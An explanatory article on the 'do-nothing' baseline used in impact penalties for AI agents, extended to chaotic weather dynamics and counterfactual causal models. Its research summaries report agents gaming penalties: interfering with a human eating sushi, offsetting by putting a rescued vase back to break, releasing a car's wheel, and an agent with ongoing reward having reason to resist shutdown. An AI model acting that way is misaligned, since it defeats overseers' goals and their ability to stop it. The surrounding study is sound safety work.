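# What "doing nothing" means as a baseline in chaotic and random environments

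## The do-nothing baseline and what it is used for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not require. To discourage side effects, researchers first have to measure them, and most measures compare the actual world with the do-nothing baseline, which is the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing. A researcher can compute this baseline exactly in a small, predictable simulation, but it is much less clear what the baseline is in a world with weather, crowds or random events, because things could have gone many ways without the agent.

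The usual example is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in its direct path. If the designer rewards only a quick arrival at the far side, the robot will go straight through the vase. The designer can subtract points for a broken vase, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of research questions in the field, accepts that remedy for hazards anticipated in advance. But the room contains many other things the robot could disturb. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) relates this difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in artificial intelligence about how to specify everything that an action does not change. Researchers have therefore looked for a single number that rises whenever the robot disturbs something, whether or not anyone thought to list it.

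### The penalised reward

The common vocabulary comes from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the AI company DeepMind. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which a state $s_t$ is a full description of the environment at step $t$. In the room example, the state includes the robot's location and the vase's condition. At each step the agent takes an action $a_t$ according to its policy $\pi(a_t|s_t)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves to a next state with probability $p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$. The environment is deterministic if every combination of state and action leads to a single next state with probability 1, and stochastic otherwise. One of the available actions is the no-op, which has the same effect as the agent being off for that step.

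At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\cdot d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation measure, which expresses the difference between the actual state and the baseline as a number, and $\beta$ is the weight on that number. The subtracted term is the impact penalty.

Designers subtract a penalty instead of forbidding irreversible changes because some tasks require them, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. In an illustrative case, a robot loses 1 point in time by walking around the vase, while breaking it adds 0.5 to the total deviation over the run. With $\beta=1$ the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5 points, so the robot breaks it. With $\beta=10$ the penalty is 5 points, so the robot walks around. A cooking robot that earns 50 points for an omelette would still break the eggs if the penalty were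 5 points. In practice designers tune $\beta$ by trial. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already written the same trade-off as $U=u-\mu R$. They also want the task utility $u$ to have an upper bound and the penalty $R$ to have none, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh an arbitrarily large impact.

The formula lets a designer choose separately which baseline state to compare with and how to measure deviation from it. For the measure, Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility, the change in how well the agent could pursue each of a set of other goals. A poor measure has its own faults, such as giving the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred,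 but the faults that concern the do-nothing comparison come from the baseline.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, $s'_t=s_0$. It needs no computation, and it works in the room with the vase, where nothing moves except the robot. It fails when the environment changes by itself. Turner and colleagues point out that it would penalise the agent for the movement of a clock's hands.

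Penalising an agent for changes it did not cause is unfair and, more seriously, gives the agent a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small grid-based simulation. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a hungry human at the end of the belt eats it. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the sushi off the belt on the way. The task reward therefore favours neither route, and the penalty decides. Because the sushi being eaten counts as a departure from the starting state, the agent pushes it off the belt before the human can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and it appeared in their tests with both relative reachability and attainable utility. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, did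 not produce interference, but only because the agent could not restore the starting state whatever it did. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum throughout and favoured neither route.

The inaction baseline is the state the environment would have reached by step $t$ if the agent had taken only no-ops from the beginning, written $s'_t=s_t^{(0)}$. A simulator can compute it by copying the starting state and running the copy forward $t$ steps without the agent. The human eats the sushi in the copy too, so eaten sushi no longer counts as a deviation. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a formal test, which scores policies only on the term meant to discourage side effects, without the task reward, and checks whether any policy scores better than doing nothing. If one does, the agent has an incentive to interfere. They prove that their method passes this test in deterministic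 environments, and leave the stochastic case open.

The inaction baseline has its own fault, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own effects to get back to the baseline. In a second conveyor belt example, a vase will fall off the end of the belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Once the agent has done so, the vase is whole in the actual world but broken in the do-nothing world, and the agent is penalized for the difference at every step. Since it has already collected its reward, it can minimize the remaining penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Whether offsetting happens depends partly on the deviation measure. If the measure counts only states that have become unreachable in any number of steps, the agent receives no penalty for taking the vase off, since it could always put it back, and so it has no reason to offset.

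Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop offsetting. It compares the current state with $s'_t=s_t^{(t-1)}$, the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken the same actions up to the last step and then a no-op.

Once the vase is off the belt, a no-op leaves it off, so the rescued vase becomes part of the baseline. The agent receives a penalty for the rescue once, at the step where it earns the reward, and an agent that never acts receives none.

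This repair also has a drawback. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, a no-op can no longer save the vase by the time it lands, so the agent gets no penalty for breaking it. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which runs both worlds some way into the future with no-ops before comparing them, but this does not catch every case. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase in the house. With the rollout, the agent gets a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, that becomes the default, and the agent has no reason to close it. With the inaction baseline, the agent does have a reason, because the vase is intact in the world where it does nothing.

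Closing the door is also offsetting, but here it is desirable. Krakovna said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that she had thought the stepwise baseline was clearly better until the door example changed her mind. Her 2020 paper returns to inaction from the start and uses the task reward to solve the belt problem. If the agent earns reward in every state where the vase is whole, it no longer gains by putting the vase back on the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object to this solution in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They argue that many tasks have no distinct finished state to reward, that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh real side effects in the finished state, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing the task has a reason to resist shutdown. They conclude that the field needs a new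 baseline. The stepwise baseline remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers all three baselines and chooses the stepwise one, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility with a designated baseline action.

Much of this dispute concerns agents that learn from the penalty. An agent that never receives the penalty cannot learn to lower it by offsetting. Inaction from the start therefore seems the natural baseline for grading an agent after a simulated run, and *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses it for its side-effects benchmark.

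### Two senses of doing nothing

"Had the agent done nothing" can mean that nobody ever switched the agent on, or that it was on and took only no-ops. Armstrong and Levinstein use the first sense. They imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and $\neg X$ the event that it does not. An AI has low impact if the world given $X is similar enough to the world given $\neg X$. This comparison uses conditional probabilities, which make no sense for an event that cannot happen, so the gas is needed to make $\neg X$ possible. This proposal, the earliest of these, compares two probability distributions over worlds, whereas the later formula compares two states.

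Later work mostly uses the second sense, which is easier to compute because a simulator can execute a no-op. Lindner and colleagues note that the two senses can differ, because an agent's presence alone can influence its environment. For example, people have to walk around a delivery robot standing still in a corridor, but not around one left in its crate. The first sense also has a problem. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if the gas did block the signal, the designers would probably just try again. They suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running and only its decisions can cause visible differences.

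In a gridworld where nothing reacts to a motionless agent, both senses of doing nothing give the same state. Krakovna conceded on the AXRP podcast that doing nothing is "not so well defined" outside such a gridworld.

### A no-op need not be harmless

Wainwright and Eckersley observe that an agent driving a car under the stepwise baseline may find it least disruptive to take its hands off the wheel and cause an accident. The no-op has zero deviation by definition, while steering to stay on the road greatly changes what happens next, so the baseline discourages it. Krakovna and colleagues use the same case to show that the baseline can also hide unnecessary damage. On a winding road, a no-op always leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

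Starting the comparison earlier helps only if the car was parked at the start. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed, doing nothing from the start also leads to a crash. The problem isn't limited to cars. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box.

Researchers disagree about what to do with such cases. Lindner and colleagues hold that the baseline should be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) hold that it should represent what happens by default, good or bad, because its job is to filter out outcomes the agent did not cause. The second view fits the question of what an agent changed. If the baseline is "follow the road" instead of letting go of the wheel, the comparison measures how far the agent departed from a competent driver. That is useful to know,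 but it is a different quantity, and somebody has to write the competent driver for each task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes the baseline in the side-effects literature as a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard for judging performance.

On the default view, someone still has to choose the default, and that choice can be self-serving. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats the side effects of AI agents as an insurable risk. Its contract fixes the no-op in advance, so the operator cannot pick whichever default makes an action look cheapest.

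### When the baseline is one state

All three baselines use a single symbol, $s'_t$, in the formula. This is harmless for the starting-state baseline, at least when the start is known, but the other two assume that the environment has a single well-defined inaction state at each step. Wainwright and Eckersley note in a footnote that a chaotic but deterministic environment has one, provided that the starting state is specified to arbitrary precision. With any uncertainty about the start, the inaction state could be any of many widely different states. Stochastic dynamics leave it undetermined even when the start is known perfectly.

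The conveyor belt experiments met the condition. Krakovna and colleagues used small, deterministic worlds and had a perfect simulator to compute what each no-op would do. Their determinism assumption failed in one further test, which involved an off switch, and they report no stepwise results for that test.

In the general notation, doing nothing need not lead to a single state. Turner and colleagues define a transition function that gives a probability distribution over next states. Lindner and colleagues introduce the baseline as a state and then set it equal to a distribution. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, state that under stochastic transitions the inaction baseline is in general a random variable. Some newer work starts from distributions. For example, *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) defines the effect of an action as the difference between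 two distributions of future events, which is positive where the action makes an event more likely and negative where it makes an event less likely.

If $s'_t$ is random, then $d(s_t;s'_t)$ is random too. Two do-nothing runs from the same start can end in different states. If we then use one as the baseline, the other will have a nonzero deviation, even though no agent acted in either.

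## How sensitivity to initial conditions turns one state into a distribution

Two do-nothing runs can also end in different states without any randomness if the environment is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. Outside a simulator, people always know the starting state only approximately, so they eventually can't predict which state the environment would have reached without the agent. How soon this happens depends on how fast errors grow.

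### The Lyapunov exponent and the prediction horizon

Suppose the state is a single number $x$, and a fixed rule $f$ turns each state into the next, so that $x_{t+1}=f(x_t)$. Someone estimates the start with a small error $\delta_0$. The first step multiplies this error by about $|f'(x_0)|$, the steepness of the rule at that point, the second step multiplies it by about $|f'(x_1)|$, and so on. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the long-run average of the logarithms of these factors:

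$$\lambda=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\ln|f'(x_i)|,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \delta_t\approx\delta_0e^{\lambda t}.$$

If $\lambda$ is positive, errors grow exponentially. Suppose a prediction remains useful until its error reaches some tolerance $\Delta$. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the prediction horizon:

$$t^*=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

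The initial error appears inside a logarithm, so even a large improvement in measurement extends the forecast only slightly. The formula applies only while the error is small compared with the full range of states. Strictly, $\lambda$ describes infinitely small errors over an infinitely long time. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) notes that real errors are finite and forecasts cover a limited time, so researchers usually estimate error growth by running a model from many slightly disturbed starts.

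The logistic map, $x\to4x(1-x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, has exponent $\lambda=\ln2$, so a small error doubles at each step on average. This is easiest to see with a simpler rule, which Lorenz (1963) used in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* to study a model of convection. The rule takes a number $M$ between 0 and 1 to $2M$ if $M$ is below one half, and to $2-2M$ if it is above. Its slope is 2 or −2 everywhere, so every small error doubles at every step. If $x=\sin^2(\pi M/2)$, then $4x(1-x)=\sin^2(\pi M)$, which is the value of $x$ that corresponds to the next $M$. The two rules therefore describe the same process in different coordinates, and their errors grow at the same long-run rate.

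An initial error of $10^{-10}$ takes $\ln(10^9)/\ln2\approx30$ steps to grow by a factor of $10^9$ and reach 0.1. An instrument a thousand times more precise reduces the initial error to $10^{-13}$ and extends the horizon to about 40 steps. Each further ten steps requires another thousandfold improvement.

### From a cloud of starts to a distribution

Suppose a measurement places $M$ somewhere in an interval of width $10^{-10}$, with every value equally likely. After 10 steps the interval of possible values is about $10^{-7}$ wide, and after 30 steps about 0.1 wide. By step 34 the stretched interval would be wider than the range from 0 to 1, so the rule has folded it back over itself. A few steps later the possible values of $M$ cover the range almost evenly.

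In the units of the logistic map, an even spread of $M$ corresponds to the probability density

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)}}.$$

This density is highest near the two ends. About 20% of the possible states lie below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9, while only about 6% lie between 0.45 and 0.55. Nobody can tell which value $x$ has, but each part of the range has a definite probability. These probabilities would be the same if the original narrow interval had been somewhere else.

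Lorenz (1975) observed that if we cannot determine the true starting state from measurements, we have no basis for saying which later state will follow. *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties* (Lorenz, 2005) treats the states that might be the true one as an ensemble and measures the uncertainty by how far its members typically lie from their mean. The do-nothing baseline also has to be treated as an ensemble. A copy of the environment run from the best estimate of the start gives nearly the right state before $t^*$, but after $t^*$ it gives only one of the many states that the environment could have reached. In the logistic map, two states drawn independently from the density above differ by 0.4 on average, so if a single copy were the baseline, an idle agent would deviate from it by about that much.

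This is why Wainwright and Eckersley, in their footnote on chaotic environments, make the single inaction state depend on an exact start. If the logistic map starts at exactly 0.75, it stays there forever, because $4\times0.75\times0.25=0.75$, so the do-nothing state at step 1,000 is 0.75. But someone who has measured the start as 0.75 to ten decimal places knows almost nothing about step 1,000, because the true start could be 0.75000000001. Predicting that step to within 0.1 requires knowing the start to within about $10^{-302}$. Later steps require more digits, so no fixed precision is enough for every $t$.

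A simulator can meet the condition easily. A SafeLife board is a grid of cells of a few types, and a program can copy it exactly. If the board contains no spawner, a special cell that creates new life at random, two do-nothing runs from the same board agree at every step, even if the patterns are chaotic. A physical state can't be copied exactly, and some simulators don't repeat a run exactly even from the same state. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, warn that graphics processors, the chips on which AI models usually run, can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation from identical inputs. In a chaotic simulation, those differences grow just as errors in the initial state do.

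### When better measurement stops helping

In the logistic map, measuring the starting state more precisely always extends the prediction horizon. The same is true of the equations for which Lorenz's 1963 paper is famous. They describe a layer of fluid heated from below, using three variables: the strength of the circulation, the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and the distortion of the vertical temperature profile. When Lorenz solved them on a computer, the circulation reversed direction at irregular intervals. He also proved that, in a broad class of systems whose states stay within bounds, a run that never settles into a repeating pattern is unstable, apart from some special cases that he thought uncharacteristic of real fluids. Instability here means that two states that differ imperceptibly may eventually become very different.

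Lorenz (1982) pointed out that the atmosphere's failure to repeat itself shows that it is unstable, but not how far ahead it can be forecast. In Lorenz's 1963 equations, small errors grow exponentially at a fixed average rate, so each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

The atmosphere may be even harder to predict. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some deterministic fluids are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Such a fluid has eddies of many sizes. Errors in the small eddies grow quickly and then spread to larger ones, where they grow more slowly. More precise measurement confines the initial error to smaller eddies, but errors grow faster there, so each improvement in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before.

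*Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* gives the arithmetic. In the relevant kind of turbulence, the time an error needs to climb from one scale to the next shrinks by a factor of $2^{-2/3}\approx0.63$ each time the size of the eddies halves. The total time to reach the largest scale is proportional to

$$1+0.63+0.63^2+0.63^3+\dots\approx2.7.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the last stage of the climb takes 4 days. An error that begins in infinitely small eddies then reaches the largest scale in about 10.8 days. If we already knew every eddy larger than about a thousandth of the largest size perfectly, perfect knowledge of the smaller ones would extend the forecast by only two and a half hours, to the full 10.8 days. In the logistic map, by contrast, a thousandfold improvement in the precision of the starting value always adds ten steps.

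The same idea can be written as a growth rate that depends on the size of the error. If the rate is $A\delta^{-b}$, with $A$ and $b$ positive, the horizon becomes

$$t^*=\frac{\Delta^b-\delta_0^b}{Ab},$$

which approaches $\Delta^b/(Ab)$ as the initial error goes to zero. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) proposes this kind of law as the reason weather forecasts have a finite horizon. *Predictability in the large*, which extends the Lyapunov exponent to errors of finite size, derives $b=2$ for turbulence. With that value, an initial error one tenth as large as the tolerance already gives 99% of the longest possible horizon.

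If errors grow at a fixed rate, a sufficiently precise measurement of the starting state is enough to work out the single state that doing nothing would lead to at any chosen time. But if the prediction horizon is finite, working out that state beyond the horizon requires knowing the starting state exactly.

Not every fluid meets Lorenz's conditions. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* restates them as two requirements: small-scale errors must spread to larger scales, and errors must double faster at smaller scales. It also addresses the main objection to the 1969 model, that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for an energy distribution across scales that does not belong with them. In the generalised model, predictability is unlimited for a two-dimensional flow, in which energy falls off steeply towards small scales (as the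 wavenumber to the power −3), but has a finite limit for a different type of flow with a shallower fall-off (a power of −5/3). According to Selz and Craig, the atmosphere's observed energy changes from the steep slope to the shallow one at scales below about 400 km, so any finite limit has to come mainly from small-scale motion. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) disagrees further with Lorenz, arguing from two-dimensional equations that interactions among many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable.

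### Measured limits of weather prediction

Nobody can run the atmosphere twice, so researchers use models to measure how far ahead it can be predicted. They start a model from several similar states and record how quickly the results separate.

Selz and Craig did this with ICON, a conventional weather model that solves the physical equations. They took the uncertainty in present-day starting conditions, scaled it down in steps to a thousandth of its real size, and ran five 45-day forecasts at each level. They treated predictability as lost once the variance of high-altitude winds across the forecasts reached 25% of its maximum. The predictable period lengthened steadily as the initial uncertainty fell to a tenth of its real size. Further reductions added less and less, and the period levelled off at about 12 to 13 days. The 25% threshold is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and a lower one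 would give a shorter limit.

The cause in the simulations was convection, the rising air that produces thunderstorms. In the most detailed run, with a grid spacing of 2.5 km, tiny differences, measured as wind variance, grew by a factor of about 100,000 in the first 12 hours. After about two days, they were doubling only about once a day.

Today's forecasts usually fail because their starting errors are already large and grow directly at the scale of weather systems. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that fast growth from small scales would take over only if initial errors fell to about 10% of their present size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly found that large-scale errors dominated in ensemble forecasts of two winter storms. We therefore lose the ability to predict the do-nothing state of the weather well before any fundamental limit on prediction.

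Machine-learned weather models forecast about as well as conventional ones but seem to lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of very small errors. Selz and Craig (2023) were the first to test this, in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*. They ran Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on 39 years of reconstructed weather, from starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty. After three days the wind variance across its forecasts had grown only about threefold, and was five orders of magnitude too low compared with ICON, a conventional model. If the real atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, good enough measurements would allow forecasts arbitrarily far ahead.

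In their 2026 paper, Selz and Craig extended the test to six AI models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Pangu and a much larger model, Aurora, showed no fast initial growth. GraphCast and several others did, but it came from numerical noise spread across the globe instead of from areas of rain. In two of the models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared completely when they ran on a CPU instead of a GPU.

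Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four models built to produce a range of forecasts, running 50 forecasts with each. In all four, the differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over time, as they should. The evidence that these models miss the fast early growth is weaker. At a scale of about 400 km, only one model, a version of NeuralGCM, began with small differences, and these did not grow. In the other three, the differences at that scale were already as large as they could get from the start, so they could not grow further. This paper and both papers by Selz and Craig use forecasts that start on the same date, 26 June 2021, which limits how far the results generalise.

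Selz and Craig suspect that the cause is the training data, which consist of estimates of past weather with errors far larger than the tiny differences in the test. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) also attribute it to the data, but to coarse-graining, which means leaving out small or fast motions and some variables. They tested this on a system of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, where the data contain no observation errors, using networks of the same design. The networks trained only on the slow variables, at long time steps, made accurate forecasts, and their errors grew at a fixed rate, much as in Lorenz's 1963 equations. Those trained on every variable at every step showed something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

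The same trade-off appeared in Pangu. The version with a 24-hour time step stayed skilful for 9.3 days, while the version with a 1-hour step, in which small errors grew rapidly, stayed skilful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that this rapid growth is the real butterfly effect. They also caution that a learned model isn't wrong merely because it differs from a conventional one, since most of what researchers know about the effect comes from conventional models, which are also flawed.

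A learned model used to simulate the world without the agent may produce a do-nothing distribution that is much too narrow if the starting state is known very precisely. In the 2023 test, the variance was five orders of magnitude too low, which means typical wind differences were about 300 times too small. Anyone who used that distribution as a baseline would attribute ordinary weather to the agent. The problem largely disappears with realistic starting uncertainty, where Pangu's variance after three days was about half of ICON's.

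### What chaos leaves predictable

In a chaotic system, detailed predictions fail much sooner than general ones. In the logistic map, the average of the possible states settles at 0.5 wherever the initial cloud of states lies. Lorenz noted in 1963 that the statistics of a turbulent flow often behave regularly even though its momentary patterns do not. His own equations also keep every run within bounds. Neighbouring states separate, but the volume of any cloud of states shrinks steadily, so the cloud flattens onto a thin set of surfaces. A forecaster can rule out states far from those surfaces even without knowing where on them the system will be. Climate scientists rely on such regularities when they compare many runs of a model.

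A conserved quantity stays even more predictable. In a system with no friction and no outside driving, the total energy keeps its starting value, so a 1% error in measuring it remains a 1% error. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, can move chaotically, and its angles then become unpredictable after a while. But without friction, its energy would not change. If a robot gave it a push that added energy, the change would be detectable long after it had become impossible to predict what the angles would have been if the robot had done nothing. With friction or driving, the energy need not stay constant, which is why Lorenz treated real fluids differently.

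SafeLife takes its rules from Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies according to simple rules about its neighbours. Wainwright and Eckersley report that patterns tend either to settle into fixed or repeating forms or to keep regrowing chaotically over short periods. Some benchmark levels place the agent among both repeating and random patterns. The random patterns regenerate if the agent disturbs them but the repeating ones do not, so a careful agent should go through the random ones. The benchmark can score this by comparing how often each cell is alive on average, without having to determine whether a particular cell in a random region would have been alive. One run gives a fair estimate of that average only if the environment is approximately ergodic.

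### Chaos in human affairs

Many of the agents for which people want a do-nothing baseline will work among humans, and much less is known about chaos in human systems. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes that both chaotic and orderly behaviour occur at every scale from molecules to societies.

The evidence for chaos is strongest in small parts of the nervous system. When researchers flash a light at a retina fewer than 9 times a second, its neurons respond to each flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes a second, the response repeats only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. Researchers dispute whether recordings of normal activity across the whole brain show chaos or noise. Recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, and errors in predicting them double every 0.3 to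 0.5 seconds. At that rate, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend a prediction by only 3 to 5 seconds.

AI Impacts says it has little expertise on groups of people. It cites traffic, where the flow of cars can vary chaotically, as some of the clearest evidence of chaos in groups. There is also some evidence of chaos in financial markets, but AI Impacts is sceptical of it because chaos is hard to tell apart from noise in a system with so many variables, and because traders would exploit any pattern they found until it disappeared. Historians still debate whether one person can have a lasting effect on history, which is close to asking whether history is sensitive to small changes.

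The survey gives no Lyapunov exponent for a society, so a designer cannot use the horizon formula to calculate how long the do-nothing state of a street or a market remains predictable. Some human behaviour is easy to predict far in advance, and a designer could base a comparison on that. But averages are less dependable here than in the logistic map. According to the survey, chaotic systems of this kind often have several modes of behaviour with different statistics, and the starting conditions can determine which mode they enter. In that case, a small uncertainty about the starting conditions makes even the averages of the do-nothing world uncertain.

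## What the counterfactual means when the environment is random

When an environment contains real chance, "had the agent done nothing" can mean two different things. Suppose lightning strikes a shed and burns it down one afternoon while a robot is mowing the lawn. The chance of this on any given afternoon is one in a million. Someone then asks what the garden would have looked like if the robot had stayed in its dock.

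The fresh-draw question is what would happen if the agent did nothing and chance ran again. With the weather redrawn, the shed would almost certainly still be standing. The same-luck question is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing and all chance events had turned out as they actually did. The lightning would still have struck, and the shed would have burned.

The choice matters for measuring side effects. A burnt shed is a very large deviation from a typical fresh afternoon, although the robot had nothing to do with it. A same-luck comparison includes the lightning in the baseline, so the fire does not count as the robot's side effect. Courts tend to ask the same-luck question too. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give the example of medical malpractice, where establishing fault requires showing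 that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the lapse in care. The same-luck question is much harder to answer, and knowing all of the environment's probabilities is not enough to answer it.

### Structural causal models

To hold luck fixed, we need a description that separates luck from everything else. A structural causal model does this by writing each variable as a deterministic function of its causes and of a random input. For an environment with states and actions, the model is

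$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,u_t).$$

The $u_t$ are exogenous noise, meaning random inputs that the agent does not influence. Since $f$ is deterministic, two runs with the same initial state, actions and noise go through the same states.

We can answer the fresh-draw question by replacing every action with a no-op, drawing new values of $u_t$ from their usual distribution, and running the model. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of do-nothing states.

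Answering the same-luck question takes three steps, which come from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The first, abduction, is to infer from the observed run which noise values could have produced it. The second, action, is to change the model, here by replacing the agent's actions with no-ops. The third, prediction, is to run the changed model with the inferred noise instead of new noise.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) uses an infection model in which a person becomes infected if a random number $U$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, falls below that person's risk $p$. Suppose a vaccine lowers the risk from 0.3 to 0.1, and a vaccinated person stays healthy. In the abduction step, we infer that $U$ was at least 0.1. In the action step, we remove the vaccine, which returns the risk to 0.3. In the prediction step, $U$ is uniform between 0.1 and 1, so the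 probability that it falls below 0.3, and the person is infected, is $0.2/0.9$, or about 22%.

The fresh-draw answer is 30%. The same-luck answer is lower, about 22%, because staying healthy was some evidence of good luck. The two answers agree on average. One vaccinated person in ten becomes infected, and under this rule all of them would also have become infected without the vaccine. The overall figure is therefore $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.22\approx0.3$, or 30%. Oberst and Sontag prove a general version of this for the expected reward of a policy. A designer who cares only about an agent's average effect can therefore ignore the same-luck question, but it matters for working out what the agent changed in one particular run.

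### Why transition probabilities do not settle the matter

Suppose a fair coin $U$ comes up 0 or 1 and determines an outcome in one of two ways. In model A, the outcome is $U$ whatever the agent does. In model B, the outcome is $U$ if the agent acts and $1-U$ if it does not. In both models, the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the agent acts.

Suppose the agent acts and the outcome is 1. Both models imply that $U$ was 1. Under model A, doing nothing would also have given 1, so the agent made no difference. Under model B, doing nothing would have given 0, so the agent changed the outcome.

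No experiment can tell the two models apart. If the agent acts a million times and does nothing a million times, the outcomes will split about evenly in both cases under either model. The models differ only in which outcome with the action they pair with which outcome without it for the same toss, and nobody ever observes both. A Markov decision process describes randomness only through transition probabilities, so it determines the fresh-draw distribution but leaves the same-luck answer open.

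The infection example also relied on an unstated choice of this kind. Suppose instead that unvaccinated people become infected when $U$ is below 0.3 and vaccinated people when $U$ is above 0.9, so that the vaccine protects some people but infects others who would have stayed healthy. The risks are still 30% and 10%. But a healthy vaccinated person has $U$ between 0 and 0.9, so the probability that they would have become infected without the vaccine is $0.3/0.9$, or 33%, instead of 22%.

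Epidemiologists often rule out such cases by assuming monotonicity, which means that an action that makes an outcome more likely overall never prevents that outcome in any individual case. With two actions and two outcomes, this assumption determines the answer. Oberst and Sontag describe it as plausible but untestable.

### Gumbel-max models

Most environments have more than two possible next states, and the obvious ways of modelling how chance picks among them can give odd results. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four states, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. One mechanism divides the line from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each state in order, each as long as that state's probability. It then draws a random number and picks the state whose stretch contains it. If state 2 was observed, the number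 was between 0.25 and 0.5, so the alternative action would have led to state 3, even though that action makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged.

This conclusion is strange, because the alternative action makes state 3 less likely and doesn't change the probability of state 2. If the line is ordered 1, 2, 4, 3 instead, the same reasoning leads to state 4. Both orders give the correct probabilities for both actions.

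Oberst and Sontag propose a requirement, counterfactual stability, that excludes the jump to state 3. If we observed state $i$, a different state $j$ could have occurred under the other action only if that action multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than the probability of $i$. In the example, the alternative action multiplies the probabilities of states 1 to 4 by 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5. So if we observed state 2, the alternative action could have led to state 2 or state 4, but not to state 1 or state 3.

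Their Gumbel-max model is a mechanism that meets this requirement. Each possible next state $j$ receives a score

$$\log p_j+g_j,\qquad g_j=-\log(-\log u_j),$$

where $p_j$ is its probability and $u_j$ is a separate random number between 0 and 1. The state with the highest score occurs. The transformation of $u_j$ gives $g_j$ what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and with that distribution state $j$ wins with probability exactly $p_j$. To answer a same-luck question, one finds values of the $g_j$ that would have made the observed state win, keeps them, puts in the probabilities for the no-op, and sees which state wins now. In the four-state example, state 2 would have occurred again with probability 77%, and state 4 with probability 23%.

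For the fair coin, the Gumbel-max model agrees with model A. Inaction leaves both probabilities unchanged, so the counterfactual outcome always matches the actual one. This is a convention, though many people will find it sensible. Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot distinguish their mechanism from any other with the same probabilities. In 2019 they knew of no other mechanism that satisfied counterfactual stability for every set of probabilities, but they had not proved that none existed.

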